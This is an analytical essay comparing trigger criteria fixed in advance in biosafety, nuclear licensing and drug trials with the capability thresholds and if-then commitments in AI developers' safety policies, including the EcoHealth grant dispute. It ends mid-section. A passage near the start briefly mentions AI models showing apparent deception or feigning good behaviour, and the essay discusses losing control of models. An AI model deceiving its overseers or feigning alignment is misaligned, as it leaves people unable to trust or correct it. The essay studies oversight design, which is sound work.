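# Criteria fixed in advance: biosafety, nuclear licensing and clinical trials compared with AI

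## What a criterion fixed in advance consists of

A trigger criterion is a commitment to take a given action if a given finding comes in. It differs from ordinary decision-making in that someone writes down both the finding and the action before anyone has the evidence. Biosafety officers use such criteria to decide how securely a laboratory must contain a microbe, nuclear regulators to decide whether a company may build and run a reactor, and drug regulators to judge whether a clinical trial has succeeded. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also been writing them for their own products.

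For AI, the practical question is whether people can say today which finding about a model will oblige them to act, and whether they will act when it comes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A developer that is merely willing to hold a model back can decide afresh each time, while a requirement to do so works only if someone has defined beforehand what counts as looking wrong.

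*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that people might have set in 2020, including an AI showing what looks like deception or feigning good behaviour. It argues that companies should pause because models have since met all or nearly all of them. But nobody signed those conditions in 2020, and setting conditions in hindsight is much easier because a person can pick ones that models have already met. Even signed conditions would have led to disputes over what "looks like" deception.

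### The five parts

The British rule on car tyre tread shows the parts of a criterion fixed in advance. The tread must be at least 1.6 millimetres deep across its central three quarters, and an inspector checks it every year once a car is three years old. The thing tested is the tyre on a particular car, the quantity measured is the depth of the grooves, read off a gauge, and the cutoff is 1.6 millimetres. The action, if the tread is too shallow, is to fail the car, and the owner has to replace the tyre before driving on. The last part is authority. The inspector decides what the gauge shows, but only ministers and Parliament can change the cutoff, by amending the regulations in public.

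A criterion settles a decision in advance only if it has all its parts. Without the cutoff, the inspector has to argue with each owner about what "worn" means. If no action is specified, the reading doesn't determine what happens next. If the inspector could change the cutoff, persuasive owners would have a reason to press for a change.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm of concern. Tire tread depth, for example, is a proxy for whether a car can stop on a wet road. Almost every criterion in the fields compared here relies on at least one proxy.

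### How a criterion fails

To apply a criterion as written, an inspector tests for the stated finding in the stated way and then takes the stated action, without reinterpreting, waiving or rewriting the criterion once the evidence is in. Failures to do this take several forms and leave different traces.

The figure can change before the test. Suppose ministers learn in autumn that a great many cars will fail over the winter, and lower the minimum to 1.2 millimetres. Every car then passes honestly. Changing a criterion is no sin in itself, since engineers do learn things about tyres, but it needs a change procedure, meaning a formal route with a named decision-maker and a record. Otherwise outsiders cannot tell learning from convenience. (The worry is a live one for AI: Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that 75% of the changes traced between versions of AI developers' safety policies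 weakened or removed a commitment.)

Rereading a criterion is harder to spot, because no document changes. An inspector measures 1.4 mm of tread and decides that the 1.6 mm minimum was always meant as an average over the whole tyre. A waiver is more transparent, since the inspector agrees that the tyre fails but lets the car go anyway because its owner is a nurse due on a night shift. Some waivers are sensible, and a regime can provide for them by setting conditions and requiring a record.

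The test may also never take place. The owner keeps the car at home on inspection day, or the inspector glances at the wheel without using the gauge. To an outsider this looks much like a pass, because no failed tyre is recorded.

Finally, meeting a criterion exactly does not always prevent the harm it was meant to guard against. A fifteen-year-old tyre with three millimetres of tread passes a tread-depth test, but its hardened rubber can slide on a wet corner. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described this as a specification problem: the more exactly someone defines a red line, for instance as a score on a particular benchmark, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it. Even supporters of red lines saw difficulties in making them work. One participant, a former researcher at a leading AI company, called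 red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". These are opinions from interviews, but the tyre shows that the problem also occurs outside AI.

A criterion that aims at the wrong thing also makes the other failures harder to judge. An official who sees the flaw has an honest reason to reinterpret or waive the criterion, and an official under commercial pressure will give the same reason. So a departure from the text may be in good faith, and strict compliance does not guarantee safety. For each episode, one needs to know whether the stated action followed and whether the proxy tracked the harm.

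### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes legal rules from standards by when their content is decided. The content of a rule is set before people act, while whoever judges the case sets the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because a court decides after the fact what counted as excessive. For Kaplow, a rule need not be simple, and can be one number or fifty pages of exceptions.

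Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to work out the right answer for cases that have not yet arisen. Standards take more work to use, because each driver, lawyer and judge has to work out the answer again. Rules therefore save work overall when cases are frequent and alike. If a rule takes 1,000 hours longer to write than a standard and saves half an hour at each use, it breaks even after 2,000 uses, and Britain inspects far more cars than that each year, in the tens of millions. When cases are rare or very unlike one another, the rule-writer spends those hours on situations that may never occur, and the rule will probably catch some harmless conduct and miss some that is harmful. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires.

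By this measure, the most capable AI models seem suited to standards, because a small number of developers release a few each a year and every model differs from the last. But the need for lead time favours criteria fixed in advance. A company cannot build defences against skilled thieves in the week after a worrying test result, so it needs to know early which result will call for them. It also matters who does the judging. In Kaplow's analysis, a court or an agency gives a standard its content, but under a voluntary AI policy a company does so while it has a product waiting for release.

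### The vocabulary of AI testing

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. A model that fails a task with one prompt may manage it with a better prompt, extra tools or further training, so testers have to work to bring out its abilities, which is called elicitation. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says stronger safeguards or some other action is needed. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy tying thresholds to safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these policies typically take an if-then form.

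*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares ability with two other things a threshold could measure. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count, but it is a rough proxy, since newer methods produce dangerous abilities with less computing. An estimate of the risk itself, as the probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct measure. Aviation regulators set limits of this kind per flight hour, drawing on data about past failures and an understanding of how aircraft fail. AI has no such history, so ability is used as a compromise.

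For weapons and other misuse, the most important measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always show. Measured uplift depends on what people can use when they don't have the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) takes existing public tools as the baseline. If those tools include rival AI models, each new release raises the baseline for the next one, and measured uplift can shrink while the danger stays the same. For this reason, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

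### If-then commitments

The idea of tying AI safeguards to such tests took shape in September 2023, when the group now called METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It proposed that a developer should state what level of ability it can handle safely with its present protections, and stop scaling up when a model exceeds that level. METR's list of components covers much the same ground as the five parts above, but has a separate entry for protections. The tyre rule has no equivalent, since its limit stays at 1.6 millimetres however good the road is, while an AI developer that improves its security can safely hold a more capable model.

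Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, also asked governments for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones. Until such laws existed, they wrote, big AI companies should publish "if-then" commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds.

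Such criteria appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. Someone who expects dangerous models next year also expects safeguards to be required then, while someone who never expects them is agreeing to little more than some testing. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) reports from experience advising companies as METR's policy director that managers hire more people to build safeguards once they see that missing ones could delay the next model.

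Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one commitment in detail. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, is married to Anthropic's president, and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows that commitment beside a threshold from Anthropic's first policy, which covers models that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

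| Part | Karnofsky's weapons example | Anthropic's self-replication threshold, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | An AI model, after serious elicitation | A model after each fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), and every three months |
| Quantity measured | The chance that a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, succeeds with a catastrophic weapon on the model's advice | The share of a listed set of tasks that the model completes |
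| Cutoff | A "substantial" chance, for instance above 10% | 50% |
| Action | Release the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it; otherwise do neither | Put the next level's security in place before training goes on; pause if it is not ready |
| Who decides, who may change it | The developer for now, later with outside auditors and regulators | Anthropic; its board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

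Nobody can measure Karnofsky's quantity directly, since the experiment would require people to make and release weapons. He ranks several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt comparable laboratory work on a harmless microbe, with and without the model. A human expert could stand in for a future AI over chat, to show which steps most need advice. The lowest-ranked substitute is a plain question-and-answer test, the usual method when he wrote. Such tests are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them probably cannot guide a weapon-maker, but a good score is weak evidence that it can. Developers therefore leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute.

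Cautious tests will give false alarms, and the first Anthropic policy allows for them. If a test triggers and the company's security is not ready, the company pauses training and investigates. If it concludes that the test was overly conservative, it may write new tests, amend the policy through the formal process and resume training. This is sensible engineering, but it also lets the party that most wants to continue reinterpret the criterion after seeing the result. The policy also allows a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, after consultation with governments. METR had proposed a similar escape clause, on condition that the developer tells its staff, its board and the authorities that it is using the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Two years later, Painter still listed the exact duties under such clauses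 as unresolved.

The wording of thresholds also leaves room for judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the biological-weapons thresholds of three companies. Google DeepMind's is a model capable of "significantly enabling" a non-expert, OpenAI's is one that gives "meaningfully improved assistance", and Anthropic's is one that would "substantially increase" the risk. Each adverb makes its threshold a standard in Kaplow's sense, because someone has to decide what the adverb means once the results are in. Anthropic's policy also contains a rule, the 50% figure, directly after "substantially".

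### The borrowed name

Anthropic wrote that it had loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the practices, equipment and building features for work with microbes. An AI Safety Level, like a biosafety level, refers primarily to a set of protective measures. Anthropic accepted that people would also use the label for models, so that an "ASL-3 model" is one whose abilities call for ASL-3 measures. Biosafety classifies the microbes on a separate scale, by risk group.

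A larger difference, acknowledged in the policy, is that the highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that exist today, while the upper AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it." It defined only the next level up and promised to define each later level before training models that needed the level below it.

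The borrowed name is one reason to study biosafety. Bengio and colleagues gave another reason for the comparison when they named pharmaceuticals and nuclear energy among the areas where government oversight works, and suggested that AI governance take inspiration from such technologies. The most useful reason is that the three fields test different things. Biosafety mostly deals with microbes that officials can name and list, a nuclear licence concerns one plant with a settled design, and a drug trial concerns one outcome in a defined group of patients. A general-purpose model fits none of these descriptions, and it may gain abilities after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. The choice of fields is biased, because long-lived regimes are the ones whose criteria worked well enough to survive. The occasions when officials rewrote, reinterpreted or waived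 a criterion therefore deserve as much attention as the times they applied it as written.

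## Agent lists and containment levels in biosafety

A laboratory has to decide how securely to contain a dangerous microbe before growing it. In the United States, it starts from two documents. One is a list of microbes sorted by danger, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, keeps as Appendix B to its guidelines on genetic engineering. The other is a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* (2020), which NIH publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The laboratory first looks up the microbe in the list and the matching containment in the manual, but people then have to decide a good deal for themselves.

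### Where the two scales came from

From 1969, before they had containment levels, American laboratories could consult a booklet that sorted infectious agents into four hazard classes. An early edition of CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* names the booklet as a model for its own scheme. Laboratories still lacked a full code of practice. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike published an analysis of 3,921 laboratory infections. The fourth edition of the CDC manual notes that he concluded in 1979 that the knowledge, techniques and equipment to prevent most such infections already existed.

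The other starting point was a meeting in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them biologists, gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers had voluntarily suspended some of this work the year before. The participants agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. NIH based its 1976 guidelines on that idea, with four levels of physical containment labelled P1 to P4. In 1984 the first edition of the manual set out four biosafety levels for work with microbes in general.

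The booklet had graded microbes, but the scientists at Asilomar were grading experiments. They could not rely on the microbe's name, because the experiments often involved organisms that nobody had made yet. Biosafety officers still use both kinds of scale, and people still confuse them.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* reproduces the NIH definitions of the four risk groups, which classify microbes by the danger they pose to people. Microbes in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults. Those in Risk Group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often treat or prevent. Those in Risk Group 3 cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment or prevention may exist. Those in Risk Group 4 cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment or prevention usually does not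 exist, and they pose a high risk to the community as well as to the individual.

These definitions contain no numbers, so experts have to interpret them for each microbe. The World Health Organization (WHO) worded its own four groups differently, and CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment* prints both versions side by side. In WHO's wording, a Risk Group 3 microbe does not ordinarily spread from person to person and has an effective treatment, while a Risk Group 4 microbe spreads readily and usually has no treatment. Tuberculosis spreads through the air between people and drugs can cure it, so it fits neither description exactly. NIH places it in Risk Group 3. Once an agency has classified a microbe, laboratories do not have to argue the point again.

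A biosafety level (BSL) describes a laboratory and the way people work in it. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), from the biosafety association ABSA International, sets out the requirements, and each level includes those of the level below. At BSL-1, staff wear gloves, wash their hands and do not eat at the bench. At BSL-2, the laboratory restricts entry, and staff do anything that might splash or create an aerosol (a mist of fine droplets) inside a ventilated biosafety cabinet. BSL-3 adds two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inwards, and a rule that staff open live material only in a cabinet. At BSL-4, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply, enter through airlocks and shower on the way out. Animal work has a parallel set of levels, ABSL-1 to ABSL-4.

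The numbers on the two scales often match, which can be misleading. A Risk Group 2 microbe usually ends up at BSL-2, but Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* explains that the risk group alone does not determine the biosafety level, because the planned experiment matters too. The risk group is a proxy for the chance that a particular piece of work will make somebody ill, and it reflects only the part of that chance that depends on the microbe.

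### How a laboratory reaches a level

The laboratory first reads the microbe's entry in the manual, if there is one. Specialists write these entries, called agent summary statements, which cover how people catch the disease, which laboratory infections are on record and what containment suits each type of work. CDC's *Agent Summary Statements* describes them in its introduction as only a starting point, since they cannot allow for the size of a sample, the concentration of the microbe, or a strain that has become more virulent or resistant to drugs.

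Next the laboratory looks at what its staff will do. Stony Brook University tells its researchers to consider sharp instruments, animals, large or concentrated volumes and any step that produces an aerosol, then to choose a level and extra precautions. It also tells them to review the choice with a biosafety professional and the institutional biosafety committee. Berkeley Lab's committee approves the description of the work, the risk assessment and the controls. The NIH Guidelines require such a committee to have at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution. Some experiments also need NIH's approval, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), which advises researchers to register an experiment if they are unsure of its category.

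Most biosafety decisions do not go to a federal agency. Under CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment Process*, the institution determines which risks are unacceptable, so a university largely judges its own work, with two outsiders on its biosafety committee.

The containment level for hantaviruses can vary widely. Rodents carry these viruses, and people mostly fall ill after breathing in particles from rodent urine or droppings. Some American strains cause a severe, often fatal lung disease.

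| Work with a hantavirus | Containment recommended by CDC and NIH |
|---|---|
| Testing blood serum from a possibly infected person | BSL-2 |
| Handling serum or tissue from possibly infected rodents | BSL-2 facility, BSL-3 practices |
| Growing the virus in cell culture and purifying it | BSL-3 |
| Inoculating rodents of a species that can carry the virus chronically | ABSL-4 |
| Housing infected rodents of a species that does not shed the virus | ABSL-2 |

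A patient's serum contains whatever virus the patient had, while a culture is grown to produce more of it. The last two rows both concern infected rodents, but they are two levels apart because chronically infected animals can shed the virus into their bedding and the air for a long time, while animals in the other row do not shed it. A reader could not infer this difference from the risk group alone.

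Some entries contain trigger criteria in the strict sense. A hospital laboratory may start a culture from a patient's sample at BSL-2, but once somebody suspects anthrax, CDC recommends BSL-3 practices for all further culture and analysis. Every specimen moves to BSL-4 if the suspected infection is Nipah virus, which killed about 40% of patients in its first known outbreak, in Malaysia and Singapore. In both cases, suspicion alone triggers the stricter handling.

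Other entries don't set an exact cutoff. Work with anthrax also belongs at BSL-3 when it involves "production quantities or high concentrations", and the laboratory has to judge what counts as high. For recombinant organisms, NIH sets a threshold of ten litres, above which researchers have to consider further precautions. In Kaplow's terms, the anthrax criterion is a standard and the ten-litre threshold is a rule. Biosafety officers use both.

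All of this assumes that the laboratory knows which microbe it has. A laboratory that misidentifies its sample can follow the list correctly and still use the wrong containment. Many laboratory infections with *Brucella*, a bacterium that people catch from livestock, appear to result from mishandling and misidentification. In one episode, 916 laboratory workers were at risk of infection from a vaccine strain after laboratories mishandled a proficiency-test sample. CDC also warns that automated systems can misidentify *Brucella* and anthrax bacteria.

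### What is advice and what is law

CDC and NIH describe the manual as advisory. In the foreword they acknowledge that some people treat it as a regulation, but say it should not be one because no single document can identify every possible combination of risks and precautions. The foreword to the previous edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009), made the same point but noted that laws had made the advice compulsory in places. The NIH Guidelines are binding on any institution that takes NIH funding for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material.

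The select agent list has the force of law and names microbes and toxins that the government judges could pose a severe threat to public health, animals or plants. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one must register with CDC or the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). A university committee cannot exempt its own samples by deciding they are harmless. The regulations themselves set the exceptions, such as those for small amounts of some toxins.

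The list gives laboratories a clear rule, since a microbe is either on it or not. Officials who draw up the list have more freedom. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires them to consider how an agent affects health, how contagious it is, how it spreads and whether drugs or vaccines work against it, but sets no score at which an agent must be listed. Listing an agent also doesn't set its biosafety level. A registered laboratory must write a biosafety plan suited to the agent and its intended use, and CDC and USDA advise on the plan's contents in *Select Agents and Toxins Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* (2017).

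The same Act requires the government to review and republish the list every two years, but the reviews have come more slowly. USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) completed only its third in October 2012, ten years after the Act (APHIS notice, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2012). For human health, CDC published a review in January 2017. Its next final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), appeared almost eight years later, on 17 December 2024, and took effect the following month. The old list stays in force until a late review is finished, so a laboratory may keep registering an agent that officials would no longer list, or may work without registration on one they would now add.

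The change procedure leaves a good record. Officials published the proposed changes in January 2024, and USDA issued a parallel rule alongside the final one. The revision removed three species of *Brucella* from the list, which ended the duty to register them. The recommendation to grow *Brucella* at BSL-3 stayed in place because it had never depended on the list. The 2020 manual still describes the three species as select agents.

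NIH follows a similar route when it changes its guidelines. For its new requirements on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, it published a proposal in August 2023, took public comments and then issued a final notice. The manual has no revision timetable. Potts, an NIH biosafety official, says in the slides *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* that the manual is revised when needed, with no continuing review. The previous revision dated from 2009, and work on the sixth edition began in mid-2015.

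### Microbes that are on no list

The NIH appendix that lists agents by risk group also covers agents that are not on the list, such as new microbes. Agents missing from Risk Groups 2, 3 and 4 do not fall into Risk Group 1 by default, according to NIH (2019). The laboratory has to assess them from their known and potential properties and their relationship to listed agents. The default is stricter at the highest containment level. Close relatives of BSL-4 microbes also belong at BSL-4 until researchers have enough data to justify a lower level, according to Florida State University's *BSL-4*.

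How much data is enough is usually a matter of judgement, but the manual is more definite about Cedar virus, a milder relative of Nipah found in bats. Work in a new animal model starts at ABSL-3 and stays there until someone has shown that the virus causes no observable illness in that animal. The work can then move to ABSL-2 after a risk assessment. The manual therefore states in advance which finding would justify relaxing the precaution, and whoever wants the lower level has to provide the evidence.

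Early in 2020, CDC and WHO had to advise laboratories quickly on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, though scientists had known of it for only a few weeks. They had a precedent in the first SARS virus, for which CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens Associated with SARS-CoV* recommended BSL-2 practices in a biosafety cabinet for diagnostic tests. CDC's interim advice for the new virus divided the work in the same way, with routine testing at BSL-2 and virus culture at BSL-3. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* of 19 March 2020 made the same division.

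A culture multiplies the virus, but a genetic test of a swab does not. Requiring BSL-3 for cultures but not for genetic tests was also practical, because most hospitals could not have tested anyone if the agencies had required it for every test.

The interim levels changed over time. The log in CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) lists six revisions between May and September 2020 alone, including one to the wording on virus isolation. In December 2024 CDC lowered the minimum for growing the virus to BSL-2. By then most people had some immunity, and doctors had vaccines and drugs, which is the kind of difference that separates one risk group from another. The log entry reads only "Updated biosafety guidance" and does not identify the evidence behind the change. CDC told laboratories not to apply the new level to other coronaviruses, including other members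 of the same species.

On 17 November 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, added SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses to the select agent list. These are made by deliberately inserting into SARS-CoV-2 the genetic code for features that make the first SARS virus virulent. HHS used an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, with public comment afterwards, so it did not have to wait for the next review. It had listed the first SARS virus in 2012, and it left ordinary SARS-CoV-2 off the list.

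The 2021 entry is unusual because most of the viruses it covers do not exist. A researcher can still tell from an experiment's plan whether the entry applies, by checking which sequences go into which virus. This does not require predicting how the result will behave, whereas the separate rules on what an experiment might produce do.

### WHO drops the fixed pairing

In December 2020 WHO published the fourth edition of its *Laboratory biosafety manual*, which no longer organises laboratory work around risk groups and four matching levels. All laboratories now start from core requirements, such as good technique, training and protective clothing. They add "heightened control measures" where a risk assessment shows they are needed, and a small number need maximum containment.

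WHO argued first that people had misread the old scheme by assuming that a microbe's risk group corresponds directly to a laboratory's biosafety level. As WHO explains in the manual's abstract, the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff. WHO also argued that a laboratory that builds more containment than its work requires has less money for other things, and in a poor country may not open at all. It pointed to COVID-19, where some people ran rapid tests outside laboratories while others isolated the virus under much stricter controls. WHO later rewrote its COVID-19 guidance in the new terms, asking for the core requirements plus an "appropriate selection" of heightened measures for genetic testing instead of BSL-2.

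This may not have been an improvement. An inspector can check that a room has two self-closing doors and inward airflow much more easily than whether a laboratory selected appropriate measures, and two laboratories that run the same test may choose different measures without either breaking a rule. The change also moves work from the people who write the manual to the people who use it, a drawback that Kaplow associates with standards. A good risk assessment takes experienced staff, who are scarcest in the poorly funded laboratories that WHO wanted to help.

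WHO could reply that a laboratory that can't afford BSL-3 gains nothing from a table that requires it, because the staff will either stop testing or ignore the table. This argument seems right for diagnostic work in an epidemic, but weaker for research that could wait.

The misreading does not clearly support either side. WHO's older scheme, as reproduced in Alfaisal University's *Classification of infective microorganisms by risk group*, already warned that its table "relates but does not 'equate'" risk groups to containment levels. Numbered levels may invite the mistake however carefully the warning is worded. But readers who skipped a one-sentence warning may also struggle with a scheme that requires them to reason through every case.

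Other authorities followed WHO only in part. CDC and NIH kept the four levels in their manual of the same year, although they made risk assessment its core principle. European Union law still sets a minimum containment level for each risk group. When the EU put SARS-CoV-2 in group 3 in June 2020, it made an exception for diagnostic work that did not involve culturing the virus, which could be done at level 2.

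The American manual already has much of the flexibility WHO wanted, since CDC and NIH recommend containment levels for activities and let a laboratory depart from them. But it still provides a default. A researcher who wants to grow a hantavirus at BSL-2 has to persuade a committee to go below a published recommendation, while under WHO's scheme the same researcher would have to argue for a level without a default to start from.

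Biosafety applies its lists strictly as written mainly to legal questions such as registration. For containment, the lists give a default level, and the people responsible for the work decide whether it is appropriate. An advantage of this arrangement is that the laboratory's own staff are likely to be the first to fall ill if the committee is too lenient, which gives the laboratory a reason for caution that has no close counterpart when a company judges an AI model.

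## Biology's attempts to regulate by what an organism might do

A list of microbes describes them as they were when officials drew it up, but experiments can change them. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Researchers in the field then voluntarily halted such work until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. H5N1 has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them caught it from birds. The virus was already on the select agent list, and its entry was the same whether or not it could spread between mammals. A researcher could also make a dangerous virus from a mild one that is on no list.

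The US government therefore tried to write criteria based on what an experiment might produce. It has issued four main versions since 2012, and each requires someone to predict how an organism will behave before anyone has made it.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) kept a list of agents and added a test of what the research might produce. Federal agencies had to review a project if it used one of fifteen named agents, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and if it also "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects. These included making the agent more harmful, helping it spread or get past vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent from the list.

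Meeting both tests triggered a review but did not by itself make a project "dual use research of concern", the policy's term for work that others could use to cause harm. The agency had to decide whether the results could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat. If so, it weighed the risks against the benefits and agreed a plan with the researcher to reduce the risks. It considered asking for cuts to a publication, classifying the research or ending the funding only if that plan fell short.

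The policy covered only the agents on its list, which included no coronaviruses. An agency could therefore ignore a project to make the first SARS virus spread more easily, at least under this policy.

In 2014 a companion policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such research. HHS explained that institutions are "most familiar" with the work in their own laboratories, which is true, but they also lose money if a project stops.

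### What counts as likely

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review process, set out in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2017).

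The framework defines a potential pandemic pathogen by its properties and has no list of organisms. The pathogen must be "likely highly transmissible and likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" among people, and also "likely highly virulent". An enhanced one results from raising a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Natural viruses and the products of surveillance and vaccine work are exempt.

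HHS did not specify a probability for "likely" or a scale for "highly". Researchers can't infect volunteers with a possible pandemic virus to see how it behaves in people, so they extrapolate from cells and animals. The framework covers research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen, and it leaves that judgment to the agency considering whether to fund the project. By then, outside or internal experts have already judged the proposal scientifically sound, and the agency has some reason to want the research done.

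Once an agency refers a project, the process becomes much stricter. A multidisciplinary group, which reviews only referred projects, applies eight criteria, one of which is that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. If the project fails any of them, the group must recommend against funding.

Two early referrals went as the text prescribed. *Research Reviews*, a page kept by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes two projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. The funding agency referred them in 2018, and the review group found them acceptable with changes, which became terms of the awards. Neither case tested the wording much, because officials had identified the work as risky four years earlier.

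### The tenfold condition

The best-known attempt to use a numerical criterion was in a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. In 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, began funding the group to study bat coronaviruses in China, and some of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The plans included viruses that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and in May 2016 NIH staff asked whether the funding pause applied.

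EcoHealth replied that it did not, since nobody had shown that the parent virus infected people. It also offered to stop experiments with any combined virus that grew more than ten times better than its parent, and to send NIH the data. NIH accepted in July 2016 and wrote the offer into the terms of the grant.

This looks like a better trigger criterion than anything in the policies because it had a thing to be tested, a quantity, a cutoff and an action. But the terms did not specify how to measure growth. A laboratory can measure it in cells or in animals, early or late in an infection, and by counting either infectious virus or copies of the virus's genetic material. These methods can give different results.

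EcoHealth's annual report of April 2018 included results from mice altered to carry the human protein that the viruses attach to. In the first days of infection, mice given the combined viruses had far more than ten times as much viral genetic material in their lungs as mice given the parent virus. The gap closed later in the infection. EcoHealth did not stop the work or flag the result as meeting the condition, and NIH approved another year of funding.

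The next annual report was due in September 2019, but EcoHealth did not submit it until August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, but NIH found no evidence of this. In the report, mice infected with one of the combined viruses became sicker than mice infected with the parent virus. On 20 October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report this finding right away, as its grant required. Tabak cited the animals' illness, although the grant's reporting condition concerned viral growth.

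EcoHealth answered within a week, saying that it had reported the growth data in April 2018 and that NIH had raised no concern. It also denied that the viruses had met the condition, arguing that the measurements counted genetic material rather than infectious virus and that the difference had not lasted.

The terms called for a halt at "evidence" of enhanced growth, and a large early excess of genetic material is surely evidence of it. EcoHealth did have an argument that the condition was not met, since copies of genetic material are not the same as infectious virus, but the halt was meant to bring in a second opinion while the result was still uncertain. EcoHealth was also right that NIH had the figures for more than three years, but a graph in an annual report is a poor substitute for stopping and giving notice.

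In January 2023, the HHS inspector general faulted both NIH and EcoHealth. NIH had given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply with the condition. It had also failed to follow up on EcoHealth's late report for nearly two years, and only after receiving it did NIH conclude that the growth had met the benchmark.

By then nobody could settle the scientific question. In November 2021 NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth did not have them, the Wuhan institute did not supply them, and in August 2022 NIH ended the institute's part of the grant. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025, citing the late report and the handling of the growth result among its reasons. (NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it.)

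The stated action did not follow when the result came in, and the penalty came almost seven years after the data were first reported. Setting a number in advance did not prevent this, because the grantee decided what the number applied to and a third party's laboratory held the raw measurements.

### Boston University and the choice of baseline

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported on a virus that combined the original strain of SARS-CoV-2 with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. Newspapers announced a deadly new strain. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports that NIH rebuked the university for not seeking the government's permission, and that the altered virus was less lethal than the original.

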